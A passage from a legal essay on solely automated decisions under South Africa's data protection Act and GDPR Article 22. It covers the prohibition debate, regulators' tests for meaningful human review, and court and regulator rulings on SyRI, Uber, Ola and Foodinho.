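| **Main wording** | A "right" not to be subject to the decision | A data subject "may not be subject" to the decision | A "right not to be subject" to the decision |
| **Who is protected** | Individuals | Individuals and, where applicable, companies | Individuals |
| **Profiling required** | Yes, an evaluation of personal aspects | Yes | No |
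| **Contract exception** | Request met, or suitable safeguards | Request met, or appropriate measures | Automation necessary for the contract, with safeguards |
| **Other authority** | A law with safeguards | A law or code of conduct with safeguards | A law with safeguards |
| **Consent exception** | No | No | Yes, if explicit |
| **Human review stated** | No | No | Yes, for contract and consent decisions |

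Section 71 is thus closer to the Directive than to the GDPR.

### A prohibition or a right to object

The Directive had left member states to choose between prohibiting these decisions and letting people object to them, and section 71 raises the same question in South Africa. If the section is a prohibition, a bank must satisfy an exception before it lets software refuse loans. If it is only a right to object, the bank doesn't have to satisfy an exception until an applicant objects. Novazi points out that applicants are unlikely to object if they do not know that software made the decision.

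Novazi prefers to read section 71 as a prohibition because that protects people by default, but considers the wording compatible with either reading. The second view rests on a misquotation, in which a data subject "shall have the right not to be subject to" such decisions. That is close to the GDPR's wording, but the South African Act's wording is "may not be subject to". A footnote elsewhere in the same article gives nearly the correct text.

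The neighbouring sections support reading section 71 as a prohibition. Section 72 provides that a responsible party "may not transfer" personal information abroad unless certain conditions apply, a rule that clearly binds whether or not anyone objects. The drafters wrote a right to object into section 70, on telephone directories. It gives people "a reasonable opportunity to object", free of charge and without unnecessary formality, and section 71 contains nothing similar.

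The drafting history also supports reading the rule as a prohibition. The Law Reform Commission repeatedly called it one, and both of its drafts used the words "may be subject" without mentioning a right. The South African law firm Werksmans also describes solely automated decisions with substantial effects as prohibited.

Two arguments from the Act's text support the other side. Section 5, which lists data subjects' rights, includes a right "not to be subject, under certain circumstances," to these decisions. The Act also uses the word "prohibited" for some other activities, such as processing sensitive information about health or religion outside the exceptions, but not in section 71.

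Neither argument is strong. The list in section 5 separates rights "to object" from the right not to be subject to an automated decision, so it gives no reason to equate them. It also includes a right not to receive certain electronic marketing, which a later section prohibits, subject to exceptions, so a right in the list can correspond to a prohibition elsewhere in the Act. The list was also a late addition. According to the speaker in the National Assembly debate, it came from the technical committee that worked on the Bill in Parliament. The missing word is weak evidence because "may not" is an ordinary way to prohibit something, as section 72 shows.

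Section 71 does not entitle the loan applicant to a decision by a human. A bank that explains its scoring and gives her a chance to respond may still let software refuse her. But because the section is a prohibition, a bank without those measures breaks the law as soon as the software refuses her, whether or not she complains.

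## The GDPR and the test of meaningful human involvement, from 2012

The European Parliament wanted the GDPR to restrict more than fully automated decisions. Under the text it adopted in 2014, important decisions based on profiling could not rest "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. The final law of 2016 kept only "solely", so the strict rules depended on whether a human had taken part, as they had under the 1995 Directive.

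### How "predominantly" dropped out

The European Commission's proposal of January 2012 stayed close to the Directive. It gave people a right not to be subject to a measure with legal or significant effects based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate or predict something about them. The main changes were an exception for consent and a mention of human intervention as one possible safeguard.

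Data protection regulators thought this rule applied too late. In the Article 29 Working Party's *Advice paper on essential elements of a definition and a provision* (2013), they objected that the proposal covered only the outcome of profiling, and asked for rules on collecting data for profiles and creating them. They also wanted people to be able to see, change and delete their profiles, and to refuse a measure based on one or have a human reconsider it. But they accepted that the article should apply only where profiling significantly affected someone, and did not ask for the word "predominantly".

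A compromise text from the Parliament used that word five months later. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, makes the text available as *Measures based on Profiling* (2013). It gave everyone a right to object to profiling. If profiling led to measures with serious effects, the organisation also needed a contract, a law or the person's consent to justify it. Such measures could not rest solely or predominantly on automated processing, and had to include a human assessment and an explanation of the decision reached after that assessment.

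This would have changed the law considerably for the loan applicant whose file an officer re-examined. A credit score is a profile, so the bank would arguably have needed one of the three grounds even though the officer had read the file, and would have had to give the applicant an explanation. Read literally, the contract ground covered only requests that the organisation had granted, so a bank that refused a loan would have needed consent or a specific law. If the officer had relied mostly on the score, the refusal would have been unlawful whatever the ground.

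The Parliament's version also had problems. The word "predominantly" would have required someone to work out how much weight the score had carried relative to everything else, when it is already hard to prove that an officer considered a file at all. The text listed a right to obtain human assessment among the safeguards, although every such decision was already supposed to include one. Because it covered only profiling, it would not have applied to automated decisions that did not evaluate the person, such as a speeding fine based purely on a camera's evidence.

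According to Thouvenin and colleagues, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, returned the article to automated decisions and to wording close to the Directive's. They found almost nothing in the preparatory documents about the final article's purpose. Cost may have been a reason for dropping "predominantly", since lenders and employers often rely heavily on scores, but this is a guess. CIPL (2017), a think tank with corporate members, welcomed the regulators' later confirmation that profiling and automated decisions are distinct under the GDPR and regulated differently.

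Parts of the Parliament's text survived. The contract exception now requires automation to be necessary, and the effects that count are "similarly" significant. Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, mentions a right to an explanation of "the decision reached after such assessment", which is almost the Parliament's phrase. The Parliament's article required a human to carry out the assessment in every case, but the recital has no such requirement to refer back to. Recitals are also not binding, and Article 22 itself does not mention an explanation.

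### Article 22, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 covers decisions based solely on automated processing, "including profiling", that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Scholars dispute whether the processing must evaluate the person in some way. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, think it need not, and their reading fits the word "including" better.

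The GDPR added the word "similarly", which was not in the Directive. The Article 29 Working Party concluded that a non-legal effect must now be about as significant as a legal one. It looked for decisions that could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or in the worst case exclude people or discriminate against them. Other people's behaviour can also lead to such an effect. In one of the Working Party's examples, a credit card company lowers a customer's limit because of how people who live in the same area and shop at the same stores have behaved.

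Paragraph 2 contains the three exceptions:

- **Contract.** The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. The Working Party accepted that a business with tens of thousands of applications for one job might need software to sift out the irrelevant ones.
- **Law.** EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. Recital 71 gives the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example.
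- **Explicit consent.** Consent must be freely given, so an employer could hardly rely on it if candidates had to agree to automated rejection in order to apply.

Under paragraph 3, a controller that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR does not specify which safeguards an authorising law must contain. According to Lazcoz and de Hert, member states have chosen different safeguards and authorised different degrees of automation.

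Paragraph 4 is stricter about sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or religion. A solely automated decision may use them only if one of the three exceptions applies and either the person has explicitly consented to their use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. The Commission's proposal was weaker because it barred only processing based *solely* on sensitive data. Under that wording, a program could have rejected someone based on their health record and their postcode.

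A human-involved decision can use sensitive data in more situations than a solely automated one. For instance, the GDPR's general rules allow health professionals to use medical data to assess whether an employee is fit for work, but software that made that assessment alone could not rely on this ground.

### What a human reviewer removes

An employer that lets software reject candidates therefore needs an exception, must provide safeguards and can make little use of sensitive data. Under Articles 13 and 14, it must also tell candidates about the automated decision-making in the notice about the use of their data, and include meaningful information about its logic, significance and likely consequences. Candidates can ask for the same information later under Article 15.

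These information duties refer to the decisions described in Article 22, so a controller can avoid them by giving a human a real part in the decision. The words "at least in those cases" leave some room to require an explanation of the logic in other cases too, and the regulators recommended informing people regardless. But Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, warns that controllers may read the duties narrowly and provide nothing. A breach is then very hard to detect, because the candidate never receives the notice that would have revealed an automated decision to challenge.

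Even slight human involvement may be enough to take a decision outside the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, whom Lazcoz and de Hert discuss, criticised the rule because controllers often add a nominal human to avoid its duties. Their concern rested on the German credit-score judgment of 2014, which interpreted the earlier Data Protection Directive. Lazcoz and de Hert doubt that this judgment is a good guide to the GDPR, since regulators have rejected the idea that such slight involvement is enough.

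The duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment covers both solely automated and human-involved decisions. A controller must complete this written analysis of the risks, and of the measures against them, before starting processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Article 35(3)(a) requires one for any systematic and extensive evaluation of people that is "based on automated processing" and leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Because the provision does not contain the word "solely", an employer that uses automated scoring for every candidate must assess the risks even if a recruiter reads every application with care.

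This shows that the legislators could write a rule for computer-assisted decisions when they wanted one. But an impact assessment is of little direct use to a rejected candidate. The employer does not have to publish it, and it covers the system as a whole, so it would not tell her why the employer turned her down.

### A prohibition or a right to invoke

For years, lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that people have to invoke. As with South Africa's section 71, the answer determines whether an employer needs an exception before it lets software reject candidates, or only once a candidate objects. It also affects fines, because under a prohibition a regulator can fine an employer without an exception as soon as the software rejects its first candidate, even if nobody is harmed.

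Most scholars agree with the Working Party that Article 22 is a prohibition. Recital 71 says that such decisions "should be allowed" in the excepted cases, which implies that they are otherwise forbidden. The Working Party also compared Article 22 with the right to object in Article 21, which controllers must explicitly bring to people's attention. Article 22 has no equivalent duty, as one would expect if it protects people whether or not they invoke it.

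The consent exception is probably the best textual argument for reading Article 22 as a prohibition. If Article 22 applied only when people invoked it, anyone willing to accept an automated decision could choose not to invoke it, and the exception would be pointless. Thouvenin and colleagues call this a powerful argument, although they conclude that Article 22 is not a prohibition.

Their own case starts from the word "right", which appears in most if not all language versions of the article. The article is also in the chapter on data subjects' rights, whereas a prohibition would have fitted better in the chapter on principles. They find it odd that controllers must inform people about decision-making "referred to in Article 22(1)" if Article 22(1) forbids it. Finally, they point to the directive on police data, which the EU adopted on the same day as the GDPR. It requires member states to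 prohibit solely automated decisions with adverse legal or significant effects unless a law authorises them, so the drafters knew how to write a prohibition.

The comparison with the police directive is weaker than it looks. Thouvenin and colleagues mention in a footnote that the directive's preamble describes its prohibition as a "right not to be subject to" a decision, so EU drafters used the GDPR's phrase for a rule that was clearly a prohibition. The reference to paragraph 1 in the information duties is not so odd either. That paragraph describes this type of decision, so a duty to inform people about the permitted ones would naturally refer to it.

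Thouvenin and colleagues also argue that, if such a rule is meant to protect human dignity, letting people choose between a human and a machine is more respectful than choosing for them. This works only if people know that software will decide and can refuse it without harming their chances, and a job applicant may not be sure of either. Thouvenin and colleagues add that the draft AI Act of 2021 allowed most AI systems, many without special conditions, and that the GDPR should be read consistently with it. But a law can allow companies to sell and use scoring software in general and still restrict what an employer may do with it.

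Their argument about quality is more serious. They see no good reason to keep assuming that automated decisions are generally worse than human ones, since people tire, rely on rules of thumb and have biases of their own. But if they are right, their argument gives us reason to doubt whether the law should require human involvement at all, as well as reason to prefer one reading of Article 22.

The Court of Justice adopted the prohibition reading in 2023, although the amendments proposed since then would reword the article.

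### The regulators' test

On either reading, enough human involvement takes a decision out of Article 22. The Working Party set out its test for this in guidelines revised in February 2018 and endorsed that year by its successor, the European Data Protection Board. The controller must ensure that human oversight is meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The controller should record in its impact assessment how far humans are involved and at what stage.

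Authority and competence are separate requirements. A trainee may see that the software has misread an application but be unable to correct it, while a senior manager who could correct it may not know what the score measures. Even someone with both must actually influence the decision, because the guidelines treat it as solely automated if a person routinely applies the software's profiles without affecting the result.

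The test achieves part of what the Parliament had wanted. If a recruiter always follows the score, Article 22 still applies, even if a person signs the letter. The Parliament's text would also have covered a recruiter who reads each application but gives the score nine-tenths of the weight. Under the test, the strict rules do not apply in that case because the recruiter has some real influence on the decision.

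The requirement to consider all the relevant data is demanding, and perhaps unrealistic. Lazcoz and de Hert quote an objection from the legal scholar Maja Brkan. A human can thoroughly check a score that simply adds up facts about one person, but it is unclear how a reviewer could justify a different answer when the score depends on complex relations in a large body of data about many people. A sensible reading would probably require the reviewer to consider everything relevant about the applicant, but not to reconstruct the whole calculation.

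The guidelines are also unclear about a reviewer who considers only the facts the software used. In their example of a decision that is not solely automated, the human "takes account of other factors" besides the software's recommendation. A recruiter might check only the facts that the software used, find them correct and agree with the result. She has not taken account of other factors, but it would be strange to call her review a token gesture if she could have changed the result and would have done so on finding a mistake.

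At first, national regulators adopted the test and added little to it. The British authority, for example, asked whether someone reviews the decision before it takes effect and "has discretion to alter it". Lazcoz and de Hert wondered whether the word "meaningful" had settled the dispute or only moved it to another level of vagueness.

### One rejected application, checked point by point

Regulators have since broken the test down into criteria an organisation can check. In March 2024 the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) published *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, which covers a reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. The law firm Hogan Lovells summarises the questions that follow from these, such as whether the procedure lets the reviewer step in at the right moment, with the necessary information and a realistic amount of time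 to deal with the decision.

In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published a draft tool for comment, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). It was meant for controllers and for data protection officers, who monitor compliance inside an organisation. The draft drew on court decisions, research and the experience of the authority's staff, and quoted Lazcoz and de Hert's remark that the scarce case law doesn't make the task easier. The authority had also discussed the draft with its European counterparts. That July, the authority announced the finished guidance in *Betere besluitvorming met AI* (2025), with loan and job applications as examples.

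In September 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Its conditions, as listed in Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), focus more on the reviewer's working environment. For example, reviewers should be able to override the system without fear of repercussions, and the interface should be clear and intuitive.

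To see how such a checklist works, suppose a logistics company receives 1,200 applications for a planning job. Its software scores them all and recommends rejecting 900. A recruiter has five hours to confirm or change these recommendations, or 20 seconds each. The software scored one of the 900 candidates as having no degree because it does not recognise the foreign university where she earned hers. The recruiter confirms her rejection.

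| Question | What the company's records show | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Could the recruiter change the result? | She may move any candidate to the interview list | Yes |
| Could she step in before it took effect? | Rejection emails wait for her confirmation | Yes |
| Did she understand the system? | She had an hour's demonstration, which did not cover foreign degrees | Not well enough |
| Did she have the information she needed? | She could open the application, but the screen gave no reasons for the score | Partly |
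| Was she free to disagree? | She must justify every candidate she saves, but no rejection | Doubtful |
| Did she have enough time? | 20 seconds per candidate | No |
| Did she use her powers in this case? | The log shows that she did not open the application | No |

The decision was solely automated because, as the answer on the last line shows, nobody looked at anything except the score. The company therefore needed an exception. It might point to the first two answers, which are the easiest to document, but a job description and a confirmation button show only that the recruiter could have intervened.

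If the recruiter spent ten minutes reading another candidate's application that same afternoon and rejected it for a reason of her own, that rejection would probably be human-involved, even though the company's procedure was the same. This is a fair reading because Article 22 concerns individual decisions, but it is awkward for the company, which has to tell candidates about solely automated decisions when it collects their data, before anyone knows which applications the recruiter will open. A company that wants to rely on human involvement therefore has to organise the work so that a real review takes place every time.

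To make the recruiter's involvement meaningful, the company could give her more time, show her the reasons for each score and stop asking her to justify only her disagreements. Or it could have her study the 100 candidates closest to the cut-off and leave the other 800 rejections to the software. Those 800 would openly be solely automated decisions. The company would have to show that automation was necessary, which would be harder with 1,200 applications than with the tens of thousands in the regulators' example.

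New tools make some of these answers less reliable. If the recruiter had an AI assistant summarise each application, 20 seconds might look like enough time, but she would be checking one program's output against another's. Lorenzo Cotino, the Spanish authority's president, warned in May 2026 that supervision is already being automated, according to apd.cat's *The AEPD warns in Madrid that AI demands more human control* (2026).

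### A human before the decision or only on request

The recruiter in this example was supposed to act before the rejection. If the company relies on the contract or consent exception instead, Article 22(3) entitles the candidate to human intervention afterwards, but only if she asks for it. Lazcoz and de Hert call the first arrangement a human in the loop and the second a human out of the loop. In their examples, taken from a 2020 European Commission paper, a refusal of social security benefits takes effect only after a human approves it, while a refusal of a credit card takes effect immediately and a human can review it later.

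A human in the loop is part of how the organisation decides and must be involved in every case, whether or not the person affected knows about it. A human who acts on request is there to help that person contest a decision that software has already made. The regulators' guidelines require both to have the authority and competence to change the result, but the human who acts on request must also consider any additional information the person has provided.

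Each arrangement has a weakness that the other lacks. A recruiter who reads the application before the rejection might notice the foreign degree, but Article 22 gives the candidate no right to explain it to the recruiter. As Lazcoz and de Hert point out, people have no right even to learn about a human in the loop. If the candidate requests a review after the rejection, she can explain her degree to someone who has to listen, but the company may already have filled the job.

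Review on request also depends on who complains. Lazcoz and de Hert cite the computer scientist Reuben Binns, who argues that a successful challenge takes resources that some people have more of than others. Such review corrects only wrongful rejections, because a candidate whom the software wrongly put on the interview list has no reason to object. A human in the loop can catch both kinds of mistake, at least if the employer has her check recommended candidates as well as rejected ones.

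The GDPR never requires both human involvement before a decision and human review after it, but an employer cannot substitute one for the other. Offering every rejected candidate a careful review does not make the original rejection human-involved, so the employer still needs an exception. If a recruiter took a meaningful part in the original decision, the candidate has no right to human review under Article 22(3), even if the recruiter made a mistake.

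Article 22(3) does not say that a human must consider the candidate's views or decide her challenge. Levitina argues that further automation could not logically be the final check on an automated decision, so a human must be involved throughout. That is surely right, because a right to human intervention would mean little if the human could pass the complaint back to the software.

Lazcoz and de Hert would rely less on individual rights in either case. They see human involvement mainly as part of a controller's duty to take responsibility for its decisions and be able to prove that it complies with the law. They consider involvement meaningful when the controller can show that its reviewers help make the processing lawful, fair and accurate, which it should keep testing through its impact assessments. This standard is stricter than the regulators' test, which a recruiter with plenty of time,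 training and authority would pass even if her changes made the selection worse. Her employer could not then show that her involvement had helped.

Levitina would add a duty to tell people, in every case, that software took part in the decision, how much a human contributed and how the two interacted. The rejected candidate would then learn that a recruiter had 20 seconds for her application. She would need to know this to argue that nobody had really considered it.

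## Courts and regulators test human reviewers, 2020 to 2026

Organisations rarely volunteer what their human reviewers did, so the first courts to apply Article 22 had to work it out from what the defendant chose to disclose. The first Dutch judgment to discuss the article concerned welfare fraud, and the government had disclosed very little. In later cases against the taxi platforms Uber and Ola, judges disagreed about how much proof of human review a company had to give.

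### Secret checks in a welfare-fraud system

Dutch authorities used SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) to look for benefit and tax fraud. Municipalities, the tax authority and other public bodies supplied files containing up to 17 categories of data. A foundation called the Information Bureau replaced the names with codes, combined the files and compared them with a risk model. The government kept the model secret, but *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) repeats some of the legislature's examples, including the assumption that a person whose bank balance rises sharply within a year has probably hidden assets.

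When the software found a suspicious case, the Bureau restored the name and sent the file to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment. Officials there examined it and could issue a risk report, which marked the person as worth investigating. The public bodies in the project could then act on the report.

The parties disagreed about whether any of this amounted to meaningful human involvement. The claimants, a group of civil rights organisations, argued that the ministry only removed false positives and that the public bodies' assessment of a report after receiving it did not count. The State replied that someone had to examine each discrepancy before anyone took a decision with legal consequences, and that the exceptions in Article 22 would apply in any case.

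Officials who removed false positives could have had a real influence on who ended up with a risk report, for example by striking out a third of the names. But nobody outside the government could tell whether they did, because the ministry's method of examination was as secret as the risk model. The State withheld the model even from the court, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour if they knew its indicators. That is a much stronger reason to hide the indicators than to hide how officials checked the results.

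The Hague District Court (2020) found that a SyRI risk report had no legal effect but did significantly affect the person it named, even though the report could not be the sole basis for enforcement. Authorities could keep the report for two years, and no law required them to tell the person about it. The court declined to decide whether the reports were automated decisions under Article 22, because it could settle the case without doing so. It held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights because the legislation was too opaque and had too few safeguards. The court also saw a risk that the system would link people to fraud because of poverty or an immigrant background.

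Article 8 does not contain the word "solely", so the claimants could win without proving what the officials had done. The State's secrecy would have made an Article 22 claim hard to prove, but it counted against the State under Article 8. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that the court may have relied on Article 8 because the claimants had emphasised it, or to avoid a dispute about whether the GDPR covers every kind of fraud investigation. They consider the judgment important but its immediate effects limited, because the court ruled only on the circumstances of SyRI.

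### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Article 8 mainly binds the state, so drivers challenging Uber relied on the GDPR instead. Uber had accused them of fraud and deactivated their accounts, which ended their work through the app. They sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Over five years, two courts and the Dutch regulator reached different conclusions about whether a human had taken part in Uber's deactivations.

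| Date | Who ruled | Deactivations at issue | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Amsterdam District Court | For fraud | Meaningful |
| April 2021 | Amsterdam District Court, in Uber's absence | Six drivers accused of fraud | None |
| April 2023 | Amsterdam Court of Appeal | Four drivers accused of fraud | Not shown for three drivers, plausible for one |
| August 2026 | Dutch data protection authority | For suspected fraud or low ratings, 2018 to 2022 | None |

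In the first ruling, the district court accepted that Uber's staff meaningfully reviewed fraud cases. Uber welcomed this finding, and a spokesperson quoted by TaxiPoint referred to "manual reviews by our specialist team".

A month later the same court treated the dismissal of six other drivers as solely automated and ordered Uber to restore their accounts within a week, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The ruling was a default judgment. Uber said it had only just learned of the case, as IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says* reports. Since Uber had presented no evidence about its reviewers, the ruling is a poor guide to what a reviewer has to do.

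The 2023 appeal is much more informative. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes the process as Uber presented it. Software called ERAF used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and two members of an operational risk team then took the final decision. Internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's information and to confirm or rule out fraud on that basis.

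The Court of Appeal found that three of the four deactivations were solely automated, even though the review process, as described, would pass the European regulators' test of meaningful involvement. The reviewers could apparently change the result, and their instructions were to look beyond the software's output. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, another summary of the case, Uber said that staff in Kraków had investigated every case manually, but it did not show that this was much more than a symbolic act.

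The court wanted to know how the reviewers had influenced the decisions, but Uber did not explain. There was no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. There were also no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent. Uber had told users in its privacy notice that it used automated decision-making to deactivate people found to have committed fraud, which probably weakened its case further.

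Nobody disputed that the remaining driver had a personal interview before the deactivation. The court found that this interview made it sufficiently plausible that a human had really intervened. The same team, software and protocols therefore produced both solely automated and human-involved decisions.

An interview is useful evidence of human review because both sides can confirm it took place, and it can bring out facts missing from the trip data. But the regulators' test does not require a reviewer to speak to the person before the decision, and a careful investigator could find clear proof of fraud by studying a driver's trips for an hour without calling anyone. Relying on interviews also risks encouraging companies to add a short scripted call to every case and cite it in court, even if the caller has no power to clear the driver.

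### Pay, prices and the logic behind them

Ola's case was simpler because one of the disputed decisions, a deduction from drivers' earnings, involved no human. In March 2021 the district court ordered Ola to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), this was the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation. The Court of Appeal went further and found automated decisions in how the platforms assigned rides, calculated prices, rated drivers and estimated the probability of fraud, according to Biber (2024) in *Between Humans and Machines*. An app that matches a passenger with a driver in seconds presumably leaves no time for human review, so the difficult question about ride assignment was how seriously the decisions affected drivers.

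The Court of Appeal also ruled that, to explain a decision properly, Uber and Ola had to disclose the factors they took into account and their relative weight at an aggregate level, as Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. The information had to be complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons for the decision. The companies objected that this would reveal trade secrets. The court replied that this did not justify withholding everything, since they could protect their secrets by disclosing only part of the information.

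In October 2023 the district court confirmed that Uber had not complied with the appeal ruling requiring it to provide an explanation, and the company had to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to the drivers' union ADCU in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

### Systems without a reviewer

In June 2021, Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, a delivery company owned by Glovo, €2.6 million. Foodinho used software to score its riders and gave those with higher scores priority when booking working hours. The authority found that the scoring could exclude riders from work, and that riders had no adequate way to obtain human intervention, give their views or contest a decision. The case concerned human review that should be available on request after a decision, whereas the Uber appeal concerned humans who had supposedly acted before the decision was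 made.

In October 2022 a Foodinho rider died in a road accident in Florence while making a delivery, and the company then sent an automatic message deactivating his account for breach of its terms. Almost any human check would have prevented the message, even one too cursory to count as meaningful involvement. After a new investigation, the authority fined Foodinho another €5 million in November 2024.

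Italian courts took a stricter view of automation in public bodies. In 2016 an algorithm that the education ministry used to assign teachers to schools sent thousands of them to the wrong posts, as Biber recounts. In April 2019 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, required the algorithm to be explained in terms that both judges and citizens could understand. That September an administrative court in Lazio held that software could play only an "auxiliary and instrumental role" in administrative decisions.

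The Lazio court's standard resembles the "predominantly" wording that EU legislators had dropped from the GDPR. But the court based its reasoning on the Italian constitution and the right to a fair trial, so the ruling offers little help to someone dealing with a private company.

In the teachers' case, people had set the rules that the software applied. Kalev and Vranjanin argue in *Automated decision-making or automated decision-execution?* that Article 22 should not cover software that only carries out a decision a human has already made. On their view, if a manager decides to consider only candidates with at least three years' experience, and advertises this, a program that filters out the rest makes no decision. They criticise the data protection commissioner of the German state of Saxony for treating automated filtering of job applicants as automated decision-making even where the criteria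 had been set in advance.

Kalev and Vranjanin's argument works for one of their examples, a website that refuses foreign credit cards, but it is less convincing for job applicants. The manager has decided what to require, but not whether a particular candidate meets the requirement, and software that misreads a date can reject someone with five years' experience. ERAF also followed rules that people had presumably written or approved. If writing the rules were enough, Uber would probably not have needed a team in Kraków. Kalev and Vranjanin would limit their exception to precise criteria and fully traceable logic, which would probably exclude a judgment about fraud but still leave the rejected applicant without a remedy under Article 22.

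### What counted as evidence of human involvement

Courts and regulators have used many criteria to decide whether a human was really involved. Kalev and Vranjanin list the criteria from the Future of Privacy Forum's survey of the case law, including reporting lines and the chain of approval, staff training, internal policies, the quality of the human involvement and the stage at which it occurs. Biber cites the same survey for the point that meaningful involvement can only be assessed case by case.

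Most of these criteria describe how an organisation is set up, and it can document that it meets them even if no reviewer has ever changed a result. Such documents were enough for an Austrian court in 2020, which accepted the employment service's instructions and training as evidence that advisers would not simply follow its software's rating of job-seekers. Uber had a specialist team, two reviewers per case and written protocols, but the Court of Appeal wanted to see what the team had done with them.

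Records of the time reviewers spent on each case, the files they opened and the decisions they overrode would have helped Uber more than its protocols. If reviewers had cleared 150 of every 1,000 drivers whom the software flagged, Uber could have shown that they sometimes changed the result. It would still have had to show that someone had examined the files of the drivers who sued. Access to the underlying data matters as much as time, because a reviewer who could see only the fraud alert, and not the trips behind it, would have had little to examine.

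The burden of proof probably decided the appeal. The Court of Appeal treated the decisions as solely automated because Uber had not shown what the staff in Kraków did, though the court did not establish that they had done nothing. This is fair, because only Uber had the records, and the GDPR requires a controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the rules on processing. Both courts looked for meaningful human involvement, but the Court of Appeal demanded more proof of it, which may explain why the district court had reached the opposite conclusion two years earlier.

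### Quasi-automation

In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), the technology policy scholar Ben Wagner defines *quasi-automation* as including humans as a rubber stamp in an otherwise completely automated system, which is what the drivers said Uber was doing. His examples are self-driving cars, border searches based on airline passenger data, and content moderation on social media. In each, it is debatable how much control the human has. The title refers to a second problem, that the person who clicks the button may be blamed for a result they could not realistically change.

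Wagner argued that rules written for purely automated decisions do not apply once a human rubber-stamps the result. The European regulators had already rejected this reading of Article 22, and the court in the Uber appeal rejected it too. After that ruling, a company that adds a reviewer only to avoid the rules takes a legal risk, especially if it keeps no records of what the reviewer does.

Adding token human reviewers may still be worth the risk, since the largest sanction so far punished Uber for having no human involvement. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined it €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers automatically. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), which describes a "complete absence of human intervention", the decision covered temporary blocks for suspected fraud and temporary and permanent blocks for low ratings. Uber has appealed and, as Sterling reports in *Dutch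 regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, denies that it automated permanent deactivations.

The fine, about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, is large enough to worry any company, but its most obvious lesson is to put a person in the process. "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being," the authority's deputy chair said, in a statement quoted by PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). A company could respond by giving reviewers time and authority, but it would be much cheaper to hire a few people to click through alerts.

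Enforcement is also slow and rare. The complaint behind the fine reached the French authority in 2020, so the drivers waited six years for a decision that is now under appeal. According to figures cited by PPC Land, the Dutch authority imposed fines in only 0.03% of cases between 2018 and 2023. The drivers in the court cases had support from a union and specialist lawyers. Without either, someone who loses an account is unlikely to find out whether a person really reviewed the decision.

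These rulings probably deter the crudest quasi-automation, where a company can show only a job title and a protocol as evidence of human review. They do less to deter a company that keeps good records of superficial reviews. If it logged a two-minute inspection and a brief call for every driver, a court looking for traces of human activity would find many.

### What drivers can find out about the reviewer

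The Court of Appeal considered human involvement plausible in the case of the driver whom Uber had interviewed, so it did not find that Uber had wrongly refused that driver's request for information about automated decision-making. The other three drivers won on this point. Drivers can therefore get an explanation of the software's logic if nobody seriously reviewed their case, but may not get one if somebody did, even if the reviewer relied heavily on the software.

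The court reached this result by reading Article 15 narrowly. That article gives people a right to information about automated decision-making, "at least in those cases" covered by Article 22. The court relied partly on the English and French versions, but acknowledged that the Dutch text could include decisions that are not fully automated. Metikoš answers that the English and French versions can also be read broadly, but concedes that the court's view is understandable because the provision is unclear. In 2020 the Austrian data protection authority had granted a similar request even though the decision was not fully automated. Metikoš prefers that approach because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally takes.

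Under the narrow reading, a driver who wants the explanation has to argue that the review was a token one, although the company holds the evidence. The Court of Appeal eased this problem for drivers already in court by requiring Uber to substantiate its account. It did not give them a general right to learn how long a reviewer spent on their file, what training the reviewer had or how often the team overruled the software.

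The ordinary right of access, which applies whether or not a human took part, offers a partial way around this. In June 2023, in a case involving the Finnish bank Pankki S, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can find out when and why an organisation's staff consulted their data. They can't normally learn the employees' names unless they need them to exercise their rights effectively. If the access log shows that nobody opened a driver's file between the fraud alert and the deactivation, the driver has strong evidence of token review. But a record that someone opened the file doesn't show whether that person read it or could have changed the outcome.

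## The SCHUFA judgment and where a decision is taken, 2023 to 2026

Uber ran the fraud software and employed the people who were supposed to check its results, so nobody doubted which company had made the decision. A loan refusal often involves two companies. A credit agency calculates a score and sells it to a bank, and a bank employee looks at the score and refuses the loan. If the applicant asks for an explanation, the agency can reply that it only supplied a number and the bank decided, while the bank can reply that an employee decided and that only the agency knows how the score was calculated.

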